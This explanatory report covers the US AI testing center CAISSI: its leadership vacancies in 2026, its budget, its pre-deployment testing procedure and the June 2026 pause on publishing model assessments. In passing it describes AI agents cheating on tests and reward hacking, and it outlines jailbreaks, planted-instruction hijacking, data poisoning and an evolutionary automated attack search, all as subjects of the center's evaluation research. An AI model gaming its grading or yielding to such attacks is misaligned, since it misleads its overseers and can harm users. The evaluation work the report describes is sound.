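# CAISSI, the US government's AI testing center, without a permanent director in late 2026

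## What CAISSI is and what its director does

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a small US Commerce Department office that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. Two directors left in 2026, Collin Burns in April after a few days and Chris Fall on 20 July after three months. Since then, Arvind Raman, who heads the center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has also been CAISSI's acting director. As of 6 December 2026, the department has not named a permanent director.

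The vacancy has lasted longer than the department expected. In July its officials expected to name a successor within weeks, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). The center still had no permanent leader on 8 November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story by Garance Burke carried by ABC News. As of 5 December, NIST's list of AI news included new technical documents from the center but no appointment of a director.

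The importance of the vacancy depends on how much a director could have decided. A director probably has less power than the title suggests, because the center makes no binding rules and gets its main assignments from higher up in the government.

### Three names in three years

The center began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom. The administration placed it inside NIST, the Commerce Department agency that works on measurement methods and technical standards. Elizabeth Kelly became its first director in February 2024, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*, and a month later it had an initial budget of $10 million. Its reliance on voluntary cooperation from AI companies dates from that period. Leading companies agreed to share details of their models with it,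 and in August 2024 it announced research and testing agreements with two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

On 3 June 2025 the Trump administration's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. The title of the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described the new body as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". A week later Craig Burkhardt, then NIST's acting director, described the center's new role to an advisory committee. According to his slides, *NIST Announcements* (2025), the center stays within NIST and becomes industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems.

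So the mission shifted from AI safety in general toward service to industry, national security and competition with other countries. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's main web page, lists six duties. Three are to evaluate models for "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, to help write voluntary standards, and to work with other agencies on testing methods. The other three concern other countries: comparing American systems with those of adversaries, searching adversaries' systems for backdoors and other hidden malicious behavior, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Much of the older work continued, including the testing of models before release and the agreements with developers, which were renegotiated.

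The third name came with the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026. The order requires federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). NIST's careers page for the center, last updated on 30 September, already uses the name CAISSI.

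*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order defines superintelligence using the definition of artificial intelligence already in federal law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set. That definition would include a spam filter, whereas the AI industry usually uses the term for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. A separate legal definition may follow, since the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft one, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

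The order seems to have changed little about the center except its name. The first sentence of its mission is almost identical to the one on Burkhardt's slides from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Work from before the order keeps its old titles, so in late November the center's main page still listed a "CAISI Assessment" under a CAISSI heading. Anyone tracing the center's record has to search under all three names.

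### Where it sits in the government

CAISSI's director normally reports to the director of NIST, who reports to the Commerce Secretary. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes the center as "a research unit reporting directly to the NIST Director". The NIST director is also the Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology, and the Commerce Department's biography of Arvind Raman gives him both titles. Raman currently fills the role of the center's director as well.

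The center is not an independent agency in the usual American sense, although the Associated Press calls it "an independent division of the Commerce Department". An independent agency is outside the cabinet departments, often under a board whose members serve fixed terms. Lutnick gave the center a new name and mission by announcement, and Burns lost the directorship within days of getting it.

The center is independent in two weaker senses. It is independent of the rest of NIST because it reports directly to NIST's director rather than through a laboratory such as the Information Technology Laboratory, which runs its own AI programs. It is also separate from the companies whose models it examines, though it relies on them for early access to those models. Fall probably meant this separation when he spoke in May 2026 of "independent, rigorous measurement science". Neither kind of independence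 protects the center's findings from the secretary or the White House.

### Teams and money

The center has offices in Washington and in downtown San Francisco, close to several of the companies it works with. NIST lists six teams, all small.

Three teams do most of the work of measuring what models can do. Frontier Assessment examines the general abilities of American and foreign systems, works with developers on tests before release, and writes reports and briefings for the rest of the government. The Cyber team measures how well a model can find software flaws, write code that exploits them, and automate the steps of an attack. Chem/Bio studies models' chemical and biological abilities, including how they predict and design biological molecules, and builds benchmarks to track progress.

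Agent Security studies weaknesses in the systems themselves, especially in AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. An attacker may hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it reads, poison the data a model learns from, or "jailbreak" a model (get it to ignore its safeguards). The team also works on reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by exploiting a fault in the grading without doing the task. Applied Systems studies AI in ordinary use. Its projects include field tests in workplaces and studies of uplift, which is how much better or worse people do a task with an AI model than without one. The last team, Partnerships, manages the agreements with developers and universities and helps write guidelines and voluntary standards.

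As of 30 September 2026, none of the six teams was hiring. NIST gives no reason. Either the vacant director's post or the tight budget could explain it.

The center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press. The EA Crux Project records the same amount as the center's initial budget in March 2024. If both are right, the center's funding has not grown since its first months, although it has taken on more developers and more duties. The British comparison rests on the Associated Press alone. It implies a British budget of roughly $80 million, but this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since exchange rates move and the two governments may not count the same costs. Within the Commerce Department, the CHIPS research office announced a single award of $500 million to the company SandboxAQ, 50 times the center's annual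 budget.

The center was short of money before either director left in 2026. It probably could not have afforded more under Fall's leadership than it could that autumn.

### How a pre-deployment evaluation works

The center's most distinctive work is pre-deployment evaluation, in which it tests frontier models, those among the most capable of their time, before developers release them. NIST's 5 May 2026 release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*, gives the fullest public account of the procedure.

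The center first signs an agreement with a developer. No law requires developers to sign, and NIST says they take part "on a voluntary basis". The May release added three developers to the two that already had agreements, OpenAI and Anthropic. The center had by then renegotiated those two agreements, which dated from 2024, to match the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements also allow testing after release and other joint research.

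The developer then gives the center access to the unreleased model, often in a version with some or all of the safeguards removed. A public model will usually refuse to help with a chemical weapon, for example, and testers learn from the refusal how well the safeguard works but little about the model's underlying knowledge. Safeguards can also fail, or someone may find a way around them, so the government wants to know what the model could do without them.

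The center then begins testing. The Cyber team, for example, runs some evaluations automatically and others with help from human experts, then interprets what the results mean for national security. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they also give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that the center convenes. The agreements permit work in classified settings, but the center's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations. Other agencies presumably lead the classified ones.

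NIST says least about the last step, the report to the developer. It mentions "information-sharing" and "voluntary product improvements", which implies that the developer learns what the testers found, but it does not specify a form, a deadline or a minimum content for that feedback. Other parts of the government receive their own reports and briefings. A model can go through the whole procedure without the public hearing of it. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

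The developer then decides whether to fix a problem, add a safeguard, delay the model or release it unchanged. The center cannot block a release or compel a company to submit a model. The Associated Press compares this with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests vehicles, publishes the data and sets national standards. The center can also run tests, but the standards it helps write are voluntary.

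The center therefore influences an unreleased model by persuading its developer and by informing the rest of the government. Companies have their own reasons to cooperate. The center offers them a single official contact and evaluators with access to classified expertise, and a company may prefer to learn about a dangerous capability before its customers do. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

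Some developers publish their models' weights, the numerical values that make up the trained system. Anyone can download and run these models, so the center can test them without anyone's consent. In April 2026 it evaluated one such model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, from China. Such testing depends on staff and computing power, and hardly at all on a director's relations with the developer.

### What the director decides

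NIST describes the work of the center's teams in detail but says very little about the director's, so much of what follows is inference from the center's duties and from how similar government offices normally run.

| Area | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | The president's AI Action Plan gave the center seventeen tasks; the secretary has added directives | The director ranks the tasks and divides staff and money among them |
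| Hiring | The center has six teams, none of them hiring on 30 September 2026 | The director chooses senior staff and argues for new posts, within NIST's budget |
| Agreements with developers | The Partnerships team manages them; they reflect the secretary's directives; Fall spoke for them in May 2026 | The director settles the main terms and deals with company leaders |
| Reports | The teams write reports for the government and, at times, the public | The director approves a report before it leaves the center |
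| White House and Congress | The center coordinates with the White House science office; members of Congress have asked about its reports | The director answers for the center in both places |

CAISSI's six small teams cannot pursue all seventeen of its tasks, which range from measurement science to the analysis of global competition, with equal force on $10 million. Someone has to set priorities, and that is probably the director, who can choose only from a list that others drew up.

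The director's work on agreements is the best documented. In its May release, NIST quotes Fall speaking for the center and states that the new terms follow the secretary's directives and the Action Plan. This suggests that the director negotiates agreements and represents the center, while the secretary sets the policy. NIST does not say who signed the agreements.

Approval of reports is the weakest entry in the table. Someone at the center must judge whether a finding is sound enough to send out, and the head of a research unit ordinarily does that. It is less clear whether the director also has the final say on making a report public. NIST's director and the secretary are both above the center's director in the reporting line and can step in. The Associated Press reports that, according to two former officials, the center's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House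 office as well.

The director cannot increase the center's budget, change its mission or force a developer to cooperate. A vacancy should therefore do the most damage to work that needs one person's full attention and standing, such as recruiting senior people, persuading a reluctant company to cooperate and defending the center's findings before Congress. Evaluations under existing agreements should suffer least, because the teams know how to run them and the developers have already agreed to them.

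## The two directors who left in April and July 2026

The center's trouble keeping a director began before 2026. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department apparently did not choose a permanent successor until April 2026, when it picked Collin Burns.

### The gap after Elizabeth Kelly

Kelly had been a special assistant to President Biden for economic policy at the White House. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced her appointment as the institute's "inaugural Director" on 7 February 2024 (Commerce Department, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*; NIST, 2024). During her year in the post, the institute reached its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and began working with similar bodies abroad. She left on 5 February 2025 (Insurance Journal, *AI Safety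 Institute Director Leaves Role*, 2025), 16 days after President Trump took office, when it was not unusual for a Biden appointee to leave.

The institute was already losing standing. Trump had rescinded the Biden executive order behind much of NIST's AI guidance, and the institute's staff took no part in that month's international AI summit in Paris, according to Axios (2025).

It is unclear who ran the center for the next 14 months, or under what title. The center reported to the head of NIST, a post Craig Burkhardt held in an acting capacity in June 2025. Acting heads were common at the agency then. NIST's slides from that month list acting directors for the Communications Technology Laboratory and the Standards Coordination Office, among others. The center may well have had an acting director too, without much publicity.

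By spring 2026, the center's most visible official was its chief of staff, Andrew Kane. He introduced the center in NIST (2026), a set of slides for the agency's advisory committee dated 27 March 2026. The slides do not include a director's name for the center, but this is only limited evidence that the post was empty, because a division chief, rather than the laboratory's head, introduced the Information Technology Laboratory in the same slides.

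Straight Arrow News' July 2026 report *Third AI leader out in a year* counts Fall as the third AI testing chief the Trump administration had lost in about a year, but names only Fall and Burns. The unnamed chief could be Kelly, although she had left 17 months earlier, or an acting head from the period after her.

The center kept producing work regardless of who was in charge. According to NIST's slides, by March 2026 it had evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and published research on how AI agents cheat on tests. It had also asked the public about the security of AI agents and received about 400 replies. Draft guidelines on automated evaluations were open for comment until the end of the month.

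It had also built a system that attacks models automatically. Standard security tests use a fixed list of attacks, and they often make a model look safer than it is because real attackers adapt. The center's system instead runs an evolutionary search, in which it tries many attacks, varies the most promising ones and tries again. The center measures how hard a model is to exploit by how much searching the system needs before an attack succeeds. By that measure, Chinese models were considerably more vulnerable than American ones.

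These 14 months are the closest thing to a precedent for the vacancy that began in July 2026. They suggest that the center's technical teams can carry on for a long time without a permanent director. The evidence is limited because NIST chose what to show its advisers and had no reason to list stalled projects. NIST also asked the committee how to speed up partnerships and the recruitment of talented AI researchers. The question concerned NIST as a whole, but the lack of a director should also matter most for recruiting and winning over partners.

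### Collin Burns

Burns, an AI researcher, would have been an unusual choice for a government research post because he had worked at OpenAI and, most recently, Anthropic, two of the companies whose models the center tests. The Commerce Department picked him in April 2026, but by 23 April it had picked Fall.

News organizations have given different accounts of what happened in between. Ian Duncan of The Washington Post, citing unnamed sources, wrote that the White House had pushed Burns out after four days on the job. MeriTalk, summarizing the Post's reporting, wrote that Burns was asked to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic.

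In the department's milder account, a Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell's (2026) report for the conservative news site the Daily Signal. Mitchell's sources added that the department had made its new choice while Burns was still in the "onboarding process". The Associated Press, in the November story carried by ABC News, wrote that the director "was hired and then fired within days".

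These accounts disagree less than they seem to about whether Burns ever held the job. Onboarding usually takes up an employee's first days, so someone four days into a government post could be both on the job and still going through onboarding. The Daily Signal seems to have struggled with this question. A note under its story explains that an earlier version said Burns was leaving the center. The final version says the department changed its plan to appoint him.

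The accounts disagree more seriously about who made the decision. The Post's sources blamed the White House, whereas the Commerce official presented it as the department's own choice. Both could be accurate if the White House objected and the department then acted, which is how such a removal would normally work. The department had just selected Burns, presumably after reviewing his background, so it is hard to see why it would reverse itself within a week without outside intervention.

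The administration's open dispute with Anthropic suggests a motive, since it would have made it awkward to appoint a recent Anthropic employee to lead the government's AI testing. According to Straight Arrow News, the company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI, and in particular would not loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government usually keeps for foreign adversaries. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) adds that the dispute led to lawsuits and that the White House at one point considered an executive order against the company.

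Despite the break, parts of the government evidently still wanted Anthropic's technology. Mitchell notes that the National Security Agency was reportedly using the company's model Mythos Preview at the time, when only about 40 organizations had access to it.

The Post's explanation is probably right in outline. The motive it gives fits the timing, and the Commerce official offered no other. But the explanation rests on unnamed sources, and an ordinary worry about conflicts of interest may also have played a part, since Burns would have been judging the models of his former employers and their competitors.

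Burns cannot have changed much at the center in four days, so his removal disrupted little of the work already under way. But the center lost a director with first-hand experience of building frontier models. His removal may also have narrowed the field for later searches, because a few companies employ many of the people with that experience, and a candidate from Anthropic now had reason to expect a veto.

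### Chris Fall's three months

Fall had a more conventional background. He had directed the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term. His other posts included assistant director for defense programs at the White House science office and acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research, according to Johnson's CyberScoop article *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*. No one reported any recent connection between Fall and Anthropic.

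The department had chosen him by 23 April. According to MeriTalk, he arrived a week after the Post's report on Burns, so he probably started at the end of April.

On 5 May the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. This was the most prominent event of Fall's tenure, but he can hardly have done much of the negotiating. His selection had become public only 12 days before the announcement, and three large companies do not usually settle terms for handing over unreleased products that quickly. Most of the work must have happened earlier, when the center had no permanent director. Fall may only have approved the final terms and announced them.

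NIST's March slides also suggest that a third AI developer may have signed an agreement with the center before Fall arrived. They list "3 MOUs with Frontier labs" (memorandums of understanding, which are formal but usually non-binding agreements) beside partnerships with the UK's AI institute and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government. Until then the center had publicly announced agreements with only two such developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. However, the wording is loose enough that the "3" could cover the whole list, including the two government partners.

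The slides also give more detail than the May announcement about what these memorandums allow. The developer waives its terms of service, which would otherwise forbid jailbreaking the model or probing it for security flaws. Test results are shared in confidence to help improve the model's safeguards and testing methods.

Later in May, details of the three new agreements disappeared from the center's website. Quartz reports that the center gave no public explanation. The text of NIST's announcement survives, and nothing suggests that the companies withdrew. It is not known whether Fall, his superiors at NIST or someone higher up decided to remove the details, but the removal was an early sign that the director did not fully control the center's public communications. In June, the center was placed under a broader restriction and ordered to stop publishing its assessments of models.

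Meanwhile, the center's work was becoming more important to the administration. In June, Trump signed an executive order asking but not requiring companies to submit new models for government review before release. Johnson reported in July that the White House had come to rely on the center as one of its main ways to decide which models marked a real jump in hacking and other abilities. According to Quartz, officials were also working on a program called Gold Eagle, which would let the government decide which partners could use the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

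This new role was tested in June, when the Commerce Department, according to Straight Arrow News, made Anthropic block foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its strongest models. The department was worried that the models could be used for offensive hacking, but it lifted the restrictions after about two weeks. Anthropic said at the time that the center's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

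This description of the center's findings comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in presenting them favorably. It is also unclear how much the tests influenced the decision to lift the controls. Still, the episode shows that the center was working closely with Anthropic two months after Burns lost his post over his connection to the company, so the administration's hostility had affected the choice of director without ending the testing.

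### The resignation on 20 July

Fall's resignation became public on 20 July. Axios' *Scoop* reported that Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesperson, had confirmed it. A second spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, said that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would "continue to oversee" the center and also become its acting director.

Neither the department nor the White House gave a reason. The department told Johnson only that Fall was stepping down and that it was filling his position, and a Trump spokesperson declined to comment to Reuters, as Quartz reported.

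Fall may have left for any of several reasons, and none seems much more likely than the others. He was a scientist who had publicly supported independent measurement, and he might have disliked the order against publishing assessments, which was only weeks old. The administration was also arguing over whether to restrict Chinese AI models, a dispute that had intensified again after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released a strong new model, Kimi K3, on the Friday before his departure. Straight Arrow News reports the resignation and the dispute together but does not claim that one led to the other. Fall may also have left for personal reasons, or because he had never agreed to stay.

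A Commerce Department official told Axios that Fall's appointment "was always intended to be temporary" and that Raman had spent the previous several weeks reviewing candidates to replace Fall.

This is hard to reconcile with the department's announcement in April, when its spokesman told Mitchell that Fall would serve as "the next Director" and would bring "the scientific leadership needed" for America to lead the world in evaluating frontier models. He did not call the appointment temporary, interim or acting, though the department used one of those words for Raman in July. NIST also gave Fall's title simply as director in its May announcement, and MeriTalk called him "newly appointed" when reporting on it.

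Some circumstances support the official's account. The department chose Fall within days of dropping Burns, which left little time for a proper search, and a reliable former official is a natural stopgap. Raman had not yet taken charge of NIST, and the department might reasonably have wanted him to choose the head of a unit that would report to him.

Raman took office on 30 June, 20 days before the resignation became public. If he had been reviewing candidates for several weeks, he must have begun almost as soon as he arrived. The department therefore probably knew by early July that Fall would be leaving, which would make his exit less abrupt for his superiors than for everyone else.

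But a search in early July is weak evidence of a plan made in April. There would also have been a search if Fall had told the department in June that he wanted to leave, or if his superiors had lost confidence in him. If the department had always seen him as temporary, it had almost three months to find a successor, yet it had nobody to announce on 20 July.

The official's claim therefore remains unproven, and the public statements from April count against it. Fall and the department may have privately understood that he was temporary and not wanted to say so, since companies and other agencies might take a temporary director less seriously. It is at least as likely that the department found it convenient to call him temporary once he was leaving, because that made losing a second director in three months look planned.

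How much of the later vacancy is due to Fall's resignation depends on whether he was meant to stay. If he was a stopgap, the department had been looking for a lasting director since it dropped Burns, and his resignation only made the lack of one visible. If he was meant to stay, his resignation created the vacancy. Neither possibility explains why the department had not replaced him by December.

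### Who has led the center

| Leader | Position | Dates | Length of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | 7 February 2024 to 5 February 2025 | 12 months |
| Unclear | Andrew Kane was chief of staff in March 2026 | February 2025 to April 2026 | 14 months |
| Collin Burns | Director according to the Post; still in onboarding according to the Daily Signal | Week of 20 April 2026 | About four days |
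| Chris Fall | Director | Late April to 20 July 2026 | About three months |
| Arvind Raman | Acting director, while also director of NIST | Since 20 July 2026 | Four and a half months by 6 December 2026 |

In the 22 months after Kelly left, the center had a permanent director for only about three. Raman has already been acting director for longer than Fall was director. Comparing Fall's tenure with the months after it is a poor way to judge what the vacancy changed, because his tenure was short and the largest achievement announced during it was mostly done before he arrived. The long gap of 2025 and early 2026 is a better baseline. The center had no permanent director then either, but it could still publish its findings on named models.

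## The June 2026 order to stop publishing model assessments

On 9 June 2026, Amrith Ramkumar reported in The Wall Street Journal that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out an executive order on AI security. President Trump had signed the order a week before the article appeared. Chris Fall was still the center's director and stayed for another six weeks, so the vacancy did not cause the pause.

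The Journal relied on unnamed sources. Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, identifies Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director at the White House, as one of the officials who gave the instruction, but does not name the others. The White House did not deny the report. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. The exact wording of the instruction is not known, so it may have covered every model or only some.

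An invitation from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may explain how Cairncross, who does not run the Commerce Department, could tell one of its offices what to publish. Lutnick had asked him and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, to co-manage the center in about April, according to a later Reuters report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which repeats a story in The Information. If the unnamed Commerce official behind that story is right, Cairncross had some authority over the center, with Lutnick's consent, two months before the pause.

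The administration had also been arguing for weeks about who should assess new models. In May it was considering a bigger role for the intelligence agencies, and Cairncross proposed a new evaluation center under the Director of National Intelligence, according to Lawfare. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's page about its three new testing agreements was gone by 11 May, six days after the announcement. It is not known whether the same people were responsible for the deletion and the pause.

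### What the executive order requires

Officials linked the pause on publication to Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order deals with frontier models in a single section and does not mention the center or require anyone to stop publishing, so the pause was a separate decision.

That section gives the main work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of the Department of Homeland Security. They must consult the Commerce Department (through the director of NIST), Cairncross and the president's science adviser. They had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a classified testing process and a voluntary arrangement with developers.

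The testing process uses benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with scored answers, to measure how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. The agencies also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting Cairncross, the science adviser and the head of CISA, a shorter list that leaves out the Commerce Department.

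Under the voluntary arrangement, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and the two sides can choose those partners together. The section expressly rules out using the arrangement to create a mandatory license or permit.

The testing process is classified, but the agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not mention sharing them with the public. In a letter released on 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, interpreted the order as letting the NSA's director decide when sharing was appropriate (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The order lets the director decide which models are covered, but it does not clearly assign the decision about sharing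 to anyone.

Other parts of the order had a 30-day deadline, 2 July. One required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where government and industry would find software flaws, check them and coordinate the patches. This may help explain why secrecy appealed to the officials involved, since the agencies setting up the tests would also be handling lists of unpatched flaws.

The order did not make clear who would do the technical work. It did not specify the resources for developing benchmarks or the roles of the organizations involved, and it provided no new money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, pointed out that CISA, one of the three lead agencies, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. CAISSI already had evaluators and working agreements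 with the developers. Some officials believed the order gave a new group work CAISSI already did, according to people who spoke to the Journal.

The executive order's tests cover only cyber capabilities, but the center also tests models' knowledge of chemistry and biology. Carrying out the executive order would therefore not by itself have required the center to withhold a report on biology.

### What the center had published by June

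NIST announced on 5 May that the center had completed "more than 40" evaluations. That figure, which often appears in accounts of the center, counts tests, not public reports, and may include tests of models after release and other research.

The center had published far less. Between its renaming in June 2025 and the pause a year later, it issued three reports on named models. The first, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, covered three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The next two evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and then DeepSeek V4 Pro. NIST's list of the center's updates also includes a joint pre-deployment test with the British institute, from when the center was still the US AI Safety Institute.

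Well before June, most of the center's tests had clearly not led to a public report. The three reports cannot be compared directly with the 40 tests, because one report can cover several models and NIST does not explain how it counts. The Congressional Research Service also notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

The table includes a fourth report, which the center published after the pause began but before Fall resigned.

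| Published | Models | Who led the center | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | No known permanent director | Capabilities, cost, security, censorship, adoption |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | No known permanent director | Capabilities, censorship, adoption |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chris Fall, probably in his first days | Capabilities, cost |
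| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Chris Fall, in his last days | Capabilities, safeguards, security |

All four reports are about Chinese models and include American models only for comparison. Under the name CAISI, the center had not published a separate report on any American model, although its agreements gave it early access to several.

### An example: DeepSeek V4 Pro

The report of 1 May is a good example of what the public received. The center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It had committed to these benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which the model did badly. Two used tasks that are not public, so it is unlikely that the answers were in the model's training data. The center built one of these two, PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a working program in a different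 programming language.

The center ran the model on cloud computers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It then reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that a mistake in the center's setup wasn't causing poor results.

To combine the results, the center borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

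pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time, and its chances rise as its ability exceeds the difficulty. The center looked for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the actual successes and failures, giving each of the five subject areas equal weight. It then converted the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a given task.

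DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek's model means it had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. The center concluded that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the leading American ones.

DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a lag of about two months. Most of the difference seems to come from the choice of benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a widely used set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, which DeepSeek could not have seen, the scores were 44% and 60%. The report also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where the center compared costs.

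A company choosing between models could use all of this, but an attacker probably couldn't use much of it. The report gives scores and methods but no working attacks. The first DeepSeek report was more sensitive. It found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. A criminal could use that result to choose a model, though the jailbreak was already common and anyone could download the model and try it.

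### The arguments for secrecy and for publication

The administration has never publicly justified the pause in detail. According to Gizmodo, the Journal linked it to growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A report that ranks models by hacking ability, or describes where their safeguards fail, might show attackers which model to use. Budd accepted part of this concern in his letter, where he supported the NSA's role and warned that adversaries could steal American technology, or disrupt it by poisoning training data or planting malicious instructions.

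Secrecy may also encourage companies to share more. The executive order offers developers confidentiality, protection of their intellectual property and limits on disclosure in return for early access, so the government evidently expected companies to want these terms. A company would probably hesitate to hand over a model with its safeguards removed if it expected the government to publish the model's flaws before it had fixed them.

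Budd's letter to Cairncross and Kratsios is also the clearest early argument for publication. He wrote that open findings help later researchers, and that the center's work on DeepSeek's security flaws had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the two officials to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible".

Five Democratic senators made a related argument in a letter of 3 August, which Senator Schiff's office (2026) published. They were concerned more with the standards behind the government's decisions to restrict models than with the center's reports. The senators argued that if companies and allies cannot tell what the government is testing for, they will plan around the uncertainty and may turn to Chinese models. The senators wanted public standards that apply equally to developers with comparable models, and they asked whether independent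 experts could take part in the benchmarking.

British experience suggests that confidential access is compatible with some openness. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the UK's AI Security Institute and none found by the American center. The developers evidently kept working with the British institute even though some of its findings became public. This only partly answers the worry about confidence, because a company that publishes findings in its own document can choose what to include and when.

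The case for secrecy is strongest for test results on unreleased American models, particularly those without safeguards, and the center was already withholding those results. Its public reports covered Chinese models that anyone could download, where secrecy protects very little. A complete pause would therefore have stopped the reports there was least reason to withhold.

### How complete the pause was

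The pause was either incomplete or short. The Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June, a week after the Journal's story. The center finished assessing it on 8 July and published the assessment on 17 July, three days before Fall's resignation became public. The assessment (CAISI, 2026) covered subjects that were reportedly worrying the White House. It found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, that its safeguards allowed it to help develop software exploits, and that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

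The June instruction may never have covered Chinese models, or officials may have made an exception for this one or relaxed the pause after a few weeks. Budd's letter and the administration's interest in competition with China make an exception plausible, but no one has said publicly which explanation is right.

The pause is not obvious from the publication dates either. The center published its GLM-5.2 report 77 days after its DeepSeek V4 Pro report, and the two earlier gaps between reports were 73 and 140 days.

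In November, ABC News carried an Associated Press statement that the center "has stopped publishing its research". This was too broad, because the center had published assessments of two more Chinese models after the one in July. The pause may have mattered more for American models. The government restricted some of them in June, which gave the public more reason to want an independent view, and without the pause the center might have begun to report on them. But it had published no reports on American models in the year before the pause, so any loss can't be measured against earlier output.

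The center seems to have continued testing models. Gizmodo reported in June that it was expected to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models as before.

### What Congress asked in August

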